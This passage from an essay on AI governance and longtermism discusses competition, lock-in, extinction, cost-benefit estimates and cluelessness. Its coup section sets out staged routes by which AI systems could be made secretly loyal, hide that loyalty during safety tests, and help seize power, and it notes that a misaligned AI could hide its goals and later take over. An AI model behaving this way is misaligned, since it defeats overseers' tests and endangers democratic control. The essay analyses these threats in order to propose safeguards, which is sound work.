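Erosion could also begin well before AI replaces workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, people who work without AI may lose out. For example, a newspaper whose reporters accept whatever an assistant drafts could publish more cheaply than one whose reporters decide for themselves what matters.

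Competition doesn't always erode values. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, so airlines have a commercial reason to be safe. Competition erodes a value only when upholding it makes success harder and rivals are strong enough to take advantage.

Rules have sometimes stopped harmful competition, mainly when they covered all the important competitors. An American state that restricted child labour used to risk losing its mills to a neighbour that did not. In 1938 a federal law largely removed the neighbour's advantage by banning interstate trade in goods made with most kinds of child labour. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to international examples such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. The Protocol restricts trade with countries outside it, so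 a manufacturer gained little by moving to one. The missile treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such agreements need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on what to forbid, a way to monitor compliance, and a credible way to punish violations. Monitoring is likely to be especially hard for AI. Satellite images can show a large radar, but not whether a company has weakened the privacy settings in its software.

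Norms are weaker when nobody enforces them. Uber's engineers could switch off the brake without customers or competitors noticing. Bob Work's preference for human control of weapons depended on what adversaries did, so even a false rumour about them might have changed his mind.

Unions face a similar difficulty if they bargain with one employer at a time. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that automate more than is good for them as a group, because each company's layoffs also reduce demand for what the others sell. Bargaining between a company and its workers reduces the excess automation but cannot eliminate it, since part of the harm falls on other companies. An agreement among all the companies would address that harm, but in the model no such agreement forms.

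A union that covers a whole industry has a better chance. In 2023 striking Hollywood writers won a contract that bars the major studios from requiring writers to use AI. At the time, the studios could not easily do without the writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a union that waits until AI can do its members' work will have much less bargaining power.

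## Whether choices made during the transition would last

The third premise of the case for AI governance is that later generations could not reverse some decisions about AI, whereas most political defeats are temporary. Workers, for example, have lost bargaining power before and won it back. Longtermists depend on this premise more than anyone else does, because a mistake that people later corrected might make almost no difference to the distant future.

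### How quickly effects fade

Suppose several governments found an international agency for AI, and its influence has a 0.9 chance of surviving each century. The chance that it survives ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a hundred centuries it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is less than 0.01%. The result is very different if survival is nearly certain:

| Chance of surviving each century | After 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | After 10,000 centuries | Average duration |
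|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 1,000 years |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 | 10,000 years |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | 1 million years |

The average duration is one century divided by the chance of failure per century, so an institution that is a thousand times less likely to fail lasts a thousand times as long. A small chance of near-permanence can therefore account for most of the average. If the agency has a 99% chance of belonging in the first row and a 1% chance of belonging in the last, its influence lasts about 11,000 years on average, and 10,000 of those come from the last row. A longtermist doesn't have to think lock-in is likely, but the argument then depends on an improbable case for which there is little evidence.

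The philosopher Christian Tarsney models this kind of fading in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poorer countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, while research on preventing pandemics might avert an existential catastrophe. But later events could cancel the second benefit. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the research had saved, or a new civilisation might have replaced the old one even if the research had not saved it.

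Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further, arguing that nobody can justifiably believe that anything people do now will have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now. Part of his argument is about cluelessness, the difficulty of telling which distant effects would be good.

MacAskill wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, as a direct reply to the claim that effects wash out. He looks for effects that meet three conditions: history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good one should expect the distant future to be. An effect can meet all three without keeping anything fixed. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, that could make the long-term future better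 or worse even if the US system of government later changed completely.

### How AI could make effects last

Rulers have generally lost control of the future because their supporters deserted them, they died, their successors wanted something else, or a rival or a new technology overtook them. AI could weaken all of these causes.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a dictator with a loyal automated army and civil service would need far fewer human supporters, so it would matter less if they changed sides.

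AI could also preserve a regime's goals exactly. MacAskill summarises a method from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, for a government that already dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the police and army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases.
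3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original and has it check whether later versions have drifted from their goals.

Human institutions cannot take the last step. American judges have the text of the Constitution, but they cannot ask James Madison what it meant. However, the method requires reliable alignment, because if the first step failed without anyone noticing, the AI's own goals might be the ones that lasted.

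Death has ended many dictatorships, but in a scenario from Greaves and MacAskill, a ruler leaves power to a machine with the same goals. MacAskill imagines copies of an AI that closely imitated Stalin filling every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a ruler in power. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences someone had chosen, so even rulers who died could design their successors. A dictatorship could also design its citizens to approve of it, and would then not need to watch them.

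Early claims on space might last longest. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of about 10 billion reachable galaxies, at 99% of the speed of light, would take less energy than the Sun gives out in a minute. If settlers could easily defend a star system, the first to arrive could keep it indefinitely, but MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of whether defenders would have the advantage. Later, faster probes might also overtake the first ones. This objection is much stronger for distant galaxies than for nearby stars, because a probe at almost exactly the speed of light could make up a head start of only about five weeks over ten light years, but ten thousand years over a million light years.

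Closer to Earth, a first mover's advantage in space may well be temporary. In research for Forethought, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big lead that others could still close, and about a 5% chance that it makes a decisive advantage possible.

Lock-in could also happen without anyone seizing power. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a population that uses AI frequently and find a risk that people's values stop changing if the AI's values do not adapt along with them. James Tillman, also at Forethought, warns that rules companies write for today's models could end up governing much more capable ones, because training data, company routines, users' habits and public expectations make the rules harder to change. On its own, this inertia would hold choices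 in place far less firmly than an army of loyal robots, since a company can still decide to retrain its models.

A regime also does not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first decade, and that chance halves every decade afterwards. The chance that it never loses power is then about 81%. If the chance of losing power stayed at 10% per decade, the regime would certainly fall eventually. If the chance halved each decade but foreign rivals or new inventions kept it from dropping below 1%, the regime would probably fall within 700 years.

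The main question is whether such disruption would end. It never has in the past, and advanced AI would at first produce more inventions than ever. MacAskill replies that inventions must eventually run out, and compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. That is a reason to expect stability eventually, but whoever holds power during the transition would first have to survive the most turbulent period in history. Holden Karnofsky also argues that this century may be the most important one, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as one of the argument's weakest points and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

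### How a small group could take power

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Plotters need people who will follow orders. In August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection even in established democracies.

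The simplest way is to make AI systems openly loyal to a leader. During a crisis, a president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. Some robots would then carry out an illegal order that soldiers might have refused.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive of the company that built it. This would happen in stages:

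1. The executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow the executive's orders.
2. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no human employee is left to notice.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next and hides it during safety tests.
4. The army buys robots that these systems designed or control.
5. The executive orders the robots to seize power.

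Even without loyal AI in the army, a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than any other at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They could use it to take over the army's robots, or to secretly build an army of drones in automated factories. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress became very fast, a few months could be an enormous lead.

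All of this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to rely on it. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out. The danger is greatest if one AI project is far ahead of the rest, but it exists even without such a lead. It also exists if alignment fails, because a misaligned system that hid its goals might help with a coup and later seize power for itself.

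The assumption of sole access may be wrong. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that competitors and eventually open models will match it, which would make it harder for one group to keep such abilities to itself. But the post argues that wider access would also reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption, so it is not a complete safeguard.

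Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on safeguards before such AI exists. They say AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. No one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should use systems from several independent AI projects. Companies should log how their own staff use powerful models, have several people review the training code, and keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model to detect tampering. Outside auditors should look for hidden goals, with access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally the training code, which is more access than METR's staff at Anthropic have.

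Companies should also share access to their AI's abilities, so that no small group is alone in having them. The public, or at least all political parties, could get the AI's advice on strategy, while several government bodies would oversee weapons research.

These safeguards are hard to specify, because courts and presidents may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. They are also easy to resent, because an AI system that refuses orders too readily would be of little use to an army. A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might also be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that one side cannot rewrite a contract alone, and that many would-be rulers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible for executives, who need other people's permission for many things, but less reassuring about a popular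 head of state who has already weakened the courts and the legislature.

Protecting against coups can also conflict with protecting against racing. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging AI projects to make a race safer, but this would leave one project with a large lead and nobody outside it able to check its work. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralising AI development unless reducing other risks requires it, and would require any central project to have several overseers and share its abilities.

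A coup would not by itself amount to lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is not necessarily permanent just because power is concentrated, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction would fail. After an AI-enabled coup, strikes and mutinies might fail because AI had replaced the workers and soldiers, and the ruler's death might never come to end the regime. Foreign rivals would then be the main remaining check. That check would be much weaker if the coup took place in the leading AI country and its lead kept growing, so a coup in the United States or China would be far more likely to have permanent effects than one in a country that bought its AI from abroad.

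### Whether extinction is a special case

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026), Michelle Hutchinson questioned the growing attention to such risks. Her main reason for doubt is that the effects of people's actions usually fade, often within years, whereas extinction is permanent and therefore the clearest case of lock-in.

Hutchinson gives some good reasons for the change. Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago. AI is improving fast enough that governments may not keep up, but gradually enough for ambitious people to see what controlling it would be worth. The US government has also become less respectful of the separation of powers. But Hutchinson suspects that the change is partly social, since more people find extreme power concentration plausible than extinction, which makes power concentration a more convenient cause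 for a broad coalition.

In a reply in the comments, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from *ever* spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance that some event by then meaningfully alters the long-term value of civilisation, and a somewhat lower chance if the effect also has to be predictable.

The first figure is so low partly because MacAskill does not count an AI takeover as the end of civilisation. AI systems that took control would probably settle space themselves. MacAskill also thinks humanity would more likely than not survive a takeover, perhaps with a probability of 80% or more, because keeping some people alive would take almost none of the AI's resources. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, finds the arguments for extinction after a takeover quite compelling. But even if humans did go extinct, there would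 still be a civilisation of machines.

AI takeover poses a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks extinction is the only predictable long-term effect. To claim that preventing a takeover improves the distant future, they have to judge that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one. Someone willing to make that judgement can hardly refuse on principle to compare a democratic future with a dictator's.

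Human extinction from another cause might not leave the future empty either. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill guesses that another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation on Earth, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. That leaves about a 25% chance that no civilisation would replace ours. If the replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nothing could replace us. These are guesses about events hundreds of millions of years away, and the calculation leaves out the harm to the people who would die.

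MacAskill's 50% and 1% cannot be compared directly, because an event that "meaningfully" alters the future might alter it only a little. Suppose the events behind the 50% would each change the future's value by a tenth, while those behind the 1% would destroy all of it. In expectation, 5% of the future's value is then at stake in the first group and 1% in the second. But if people could tell which outcome was better only 60% of the time, they would be right just 20 percentage points more often than wrong. The expected gain from choosing would then be a fifth of 5%, or 1%, which equals the amount at stake in the second group.

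Hutchinson acknowledges that preventing extinction has a weakness too, since it would only delay the end if humanity died out a few decades later anyway. Ben Millwood, another commenter, notes that preventing extinction has enormous long-term value only if the risk is high now and later becomes permanently very low. People who expect the risk to fall like this usually think that settling space would make humanity too spread out to destroy. But space settlement might preserve values and social structures in the same way.

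Vasco Grilo objects to both sides that an action has a permanent effect only if the chance to act would otherwise have been lost. Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever, an extra $10,000 of campaigning would not have a permanent effect if the ban would otherwise have come a few years later. Similarly, a particular donor might be responsible for only five years of a treaty that lasts a million.

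MacAskill is right that outcomes other than extinction could have lasting effects, but Hutchinson's doubts about prediction still count against many of them. Those doubts are weakest for extreme power concentration. It is hard to say whether one distribution of star systems would be better than another in a million years, but much easier to say that a permanent dictatorship would probably be worse than a world in which people can still correct their mistakes. MacAskill adds that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

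### What can wait for more capable AI

One argument for working only on alignment now is that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other preparations irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems much better than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some problems. If AI is about to speed up the search for new drugs, for example, more searching by hand will soon make little difference. Technologies for shaping human preferences will probably come late, so having a few experts work on them may be enough for now.

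Work to prevent a seizure of power cannot wait, because an attempt could succeed with AI well short of superintelligence. The people who seized power would then control the better systems that came later, and would not use them to restore democracy. Grilo's objection is also weakest here, because after a successful coup there may be nobody able to do the same good a few years later.

Other problems have to be settled before they arise. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not speed that up much. Officials and chief executives also stay in post for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen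 before anyone expected it.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to share power and wealth if it won. A country with a 20% chance of winning would do better with a guaranteed 20% of the proceeds than with a 20% chance of all of them, because even a fifth would make it immensely rich. Once one side had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. The promise would be hard to make binding, and although AI might one day help to enforce it, that help could come too late.

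Acting early is also risky because it could lock in a mistake. In another Forethought paper, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose that every probe leaving the Solar System should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a narrow set of universal laws. They name lock-in among the drawbacks, and a badly drafted law would be very hard to repeal across millions of light years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary ban on sending settlers beyond the Solar System, which is safer because governments could lift it after more deliberation, with better AI to advise them.

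## Whether the case depends on longtermism

A permanent dictatorship would do far more harm to future generations than to people alive today, but that difference matters only to people who accept the fourth premise of the case for AI governance, that lasting effects matter greatly. Most voters give the distant future little weight. Many more people could accept the case if it also held for someone who cared only about people already alive.

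### The expected-value argument

Greaves and MacAskill compare options by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, well below the 1% to 10% that experts tend to give. They then guess that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, so each $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion. The number of lives this saves depends on how many people one counts:

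| People counted | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ future people (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ future people (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ future people (restricted estimate) | 100 |
| 8 billion people alive today | 0.008 |
| For comparison, bednets against malaria | 0.025 |

The restricted estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts a million years, with ten billion lives per century. The main estimate allows for space settlement and conscious machines, and Greaves and MacAskill think it is still too low. Even a 0.01% chance that people settle the whole Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives.

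The figure for people alive today is not theirs, but follows from the same assumptions. It is about a third of the figure for bednets, so on these cautious estimates someone who counts only present people should fund bednets. But if the risk is Ord's 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of it, then $100 saves 0.8 present lives, 32 times as many as bednets save. A longtermist's conclusion depends much less on the size of the risk. Even on the restricted estimate, AI work is 4,000 times as effective as bednets, so it would still be more effective if the assumed effect of the spending were a thousand times too large.

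Greaves and MacAskill add up everyone's welfare for simplicity, but their AI argument does not depend on this. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and so deny that it is bad in itself if future people never exist. This gives them less reason to worry about extinction, apart from the harm to those who die. But an AI takeover or a lasting dictatorship could leave a very large population with worse lives than people would otherwise have had, which is bad on most moral views.

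The argument depends on giving future welfare the same weight as present welfare. If welfare were discounted at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one 21,000th as much as a life today.

### What a government would pay to protect its own citizens

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people will pay an average of $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, then 10,000 of them will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use it to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost.

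Suppose a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, could cut the risk of a disaster that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. That would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the reduction is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person.

That is about a tenth of what the US economy produces in a year, and a family of four probably wouldn't pay $40,000 for this protection. The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about risks that are often around a tenth as large, and people can't keep paying at the same rate as the sums grow. But even if they would pay only a tenth as much, the reduction in risk would be worth $340 billion.

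Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation for real policies in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, which gives the average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

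Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme that they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. At the lowest official value of a statistical life, $7 million, this reduction is worth $1.27 trillion to Americans. If all the costs come first and all the benefits ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the programme would be worth funding for their sake alone. On assumptions that they find more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

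The argument's weak point is its estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is plausible but a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and they judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand.

Their result also supports preventing pandemics more directly than it supports governing AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring waste water for new pathogens. AI safety and governance together get up to $10 billion. At the same value per percentage point of risk, that $10 billion would pay for itself by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the decade is 1%, the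 spending would need to reduce that chance by about one part in 650. This seems achievable if someone can identify effective ways to spend the money.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some of the omissions make the result too low. It leaves out people outside the United States and disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. People may also pay more to avoid some deaths than others, and two government bodies have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents.

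The method also leaves out harms other than death, which is a more serious omission for AI governance. It would count little of the harm if a group used AI to take over the United States without killing many people, even though most Americans would pay a great deal to keep their democracy. People can value their own freedom without being longtermists, so the remedy is to include freedom in the calculation. But agencies have no standard price for freedom, and a cost-benefit analysis that omits it will favour work on pathogens over work on coups.

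Delaying useful technology also does harm. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths (an invented figure), a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.075% of the world's population. If only people alive today count, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A longtermist would accept a delay for a far smaller reduction. Rejecting longtermism therefore weakens the case for a long pause in AI development much more than the case for audits or incident reporting, which cause little delay.

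### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley consider the usual longtermist argument too strong for a democratic government to use. If losing all future generations is an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by people today is justified if it slightly lowers the risk. A government acting on this argument might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and voters would soon remove it from office.

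They also think a government that used ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures pass both the cost-benefit and longtermist tests, and further measures reduce the risk by less. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the combined risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only a further quarter of a point.

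Longtermism would still add a reason to build refuges where a few survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save too few people alive today to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but governments could pay for them if citizens wanted to help future generations. If each American contributed $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. There may be some public support for this. In one survey, the share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences.

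Longtermism also affects which catastrophe to prioritise. By Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe this century. But full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening, even though humanity would probably recover, so AI is only about twice as dangerous for people alive today. A donor who rejects longtermism could easily decide that a dollar does more good in nuclear policy, especially if they doubt the arguments that AI is dangerous.

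### If the danger never passes

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) challenges longtermists without disputing their ethics. It begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity completes a century only if it survives that century and all the earlier ones, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

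Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk but leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*, and the expected value of the future becomes *v*(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*) / *r*. The gain is the difference:

[*v*(1 − (1 − *f*)*r*) − *v*(1 − *r*)] / *r* = *vfr* / *r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out because two effects offset each other. When the risk is high, removing a given fraction of it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the survivors can expect less time before the next one. Halving this century's risk therefore gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely gains only one century's worth.

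The value of a single century is still large. Suppose the century contains ten billion lives and the total risk is 20%. If $1 billion lowers that risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, it removes a twenty-thousandth of the risk and gains 500,000 lives. That is 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bednets save. So Thorstad's model removes the trillion lives from the estimate, but leaves work on AI at least competitive with one of the best health programmes. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people alive today.

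Longtermists can change the model's assumptions in their favour, but high risk still weakens their case. If the value of each century grows linearly over time, the gain becomes *fv*/*r*. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth then gains half a century's value, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth gains 50 centuries' value. If value does not grow and the risk starts at 20%, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only 5/9 of a century's value.

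The best reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period before the risk falls to a very low level. If the danger lasts *N* centuries and the later risk is *q* per century, the gain is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*) / *q*

The first term is the extra value during the dangerous period, and is never more than *v*. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains the following number of centuries:

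| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Very large gains therefore require a short dangerous period and a very safe future after it. Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons to expect this. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would cut the risk a thousandfold. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and each country prefers to leave safety to others. Settling Mars would protect people from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

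Thorstad deliberately sets aside one reason in a footnote, that AI itself might end the danger, which leaves a large gap for a reader interested in AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that AI is mostly a transition risk, which humanity faces once, while asteroids are a state risk, which lasts as long as people are exposed to it. If people survive the arrival of superintelligence, they may not have to survive it again every century, and a benign superintelligence might also prevent the other catastrophes. The reply gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A reader asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, and was told that it was a subjective judgement.

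Even a low probability of a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by much lower risk, may be enough. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains about 16,000 centuries. A 1% chance of this scenario therefore adds 160 centuries to the expected gain. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes this point against Thorstad, who had called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive but had not shown that it was extremely unlikely.

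In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad replies that the 1% needs justification. The strong version of the hypothesis is true only if risk is very high now, falls ten-thousandfold or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for perhaps a million years. He adds that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator called Carol who tortures everyone for aeons, and nobody would give that a 1% chance. Chappell replies in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration, and that a time of perils is much more credible than Carol.

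Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and Thorstad has conceded in a forum comment that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils gives astronomical value on many assumptions. AI also gives a specific reason to expect the risk to fall, because an advanced system might prevent later catastrophes. That prospect is uncomfortable for people who work on AI governance, since a system able to prevent every catastrophe for a million years would need enormous power over everyone, and whoever controlled it could lock in their own rule. Longtermism's largest estimates of future value therefore depend on a very good solution to the problem of who controls AI.

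### Whether anyone can predict the effects

Another objection is that nobody can tell which actions make the distant future better. Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is true of trivial choices. Going to the shops today may change which people exist in a thousand years, but the effect is as likely to be good as bad, so it cancels out when comparing expected values. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill think AI safety work is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it would be too pessimistic to say it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

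Backfiring is a serious possibility, though. Some founders of OpenAI and Anthropic acted out of fear of advanced AI, yet both companies have probably made it arrive sooner. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are substantial reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them, and this kind of cluelessness is much harder to dismiss.

Suppose a proposed AI treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if it slowed the race, but raise it by 0.1 points if it drove development into secret laboratories. Someone who gives the good result a 60% chance expects the risk to fall by 0.02 points. But the evidence may support only a range of probabilities, such as 40% to 70%. The expected effect would range from a 0.02-point increase in risk to a 0.04-point reduction, and it is unclear whether to support the treaty. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen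 has argued that, under a plausible rule for such cases, effective altruists' usual rankings of causes may not follow from a concern for the long term.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that reasonable uncertainty about AI is this wide. To make spending on AI safety worse than bednets, they have to assume that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would remove just 0.001% of that risk. They consider this combination unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious. Their example covers only how small the benefit might be, and does not rule out that some AI work does net harm.

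Recent work concentrates on unawareness, meaning that people have not thought of many of the relevant possibilities. A medieval longtermist would have had no idea of the value of modern science, and might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can include a catch-all for possibilities they have not considered, and still choose rationally based on what they know. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is much more serious. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, concludes that we are not justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds, because the estimates are too imprecise to compare.

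DiGiovanni's argument has provoked considerable disagreement, including in an essay competition. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, one entry, objects that it's unclear how poorly someone must understand a decision before they should stop trusting their best guess. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another, proposes beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of estimating their effect on the whole world.

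People may have other reasons to act, such as promises or duties to those near them, so the argument does not imply that nothing matters. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, Di Giovanni (2025) looks for a way to act on such reasons when impartial concern does not settle what to do.

Cluelessness about distant effects gives longtermists no reason to switch to bednets. Saving a child's life also affects population, politics and technology for centuries, so if distant effects are too uncertain to compare, that applies to bednets as well. Cluelessness is a reason to favour global health only for people willing to ignore those effects. They can also judge AI work by its nearer effects, which may be easier to assess than its distant ones, although a treaty that drives laboratories underground could do harm within ten years.

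### Tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. Many people think it must at least be permissible to save the thousand.

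One simple remedy, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, has strange consequences. Nicholas Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the last and a far larger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up with the fanatical gamble, while someone who refuses a step has to say that no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny reduction in the chance of winning it.

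For a society, the probabilities may not be tiny enough for this to matter. People wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive because of a risk of about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, which is ten times the seat-belt risk. Thorstad objects that the chance of an *astronomical* benefit is much lower, because it also depends on a long, safe future and a particular set of moral views, both of which are uncertain.

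The difficulty is greater for individuals. On the same estimate, a $10,000 donation has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and dropping longtermism does not change that chance. With eight billion people at stake, the donation saves 0.8 lives in expectation and almost certainly saves nobody, whereas $10,000 spent on bednets saves two or three children in expectation. A donor who strongly dislikes such gambles has a good reason to prefer bednets even if donating to AI governance would save more lives in expectation. But by the same reasoning, most people should not vote, and many of them think they should because of what voters can achieve together.

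### Global health and animal welfare

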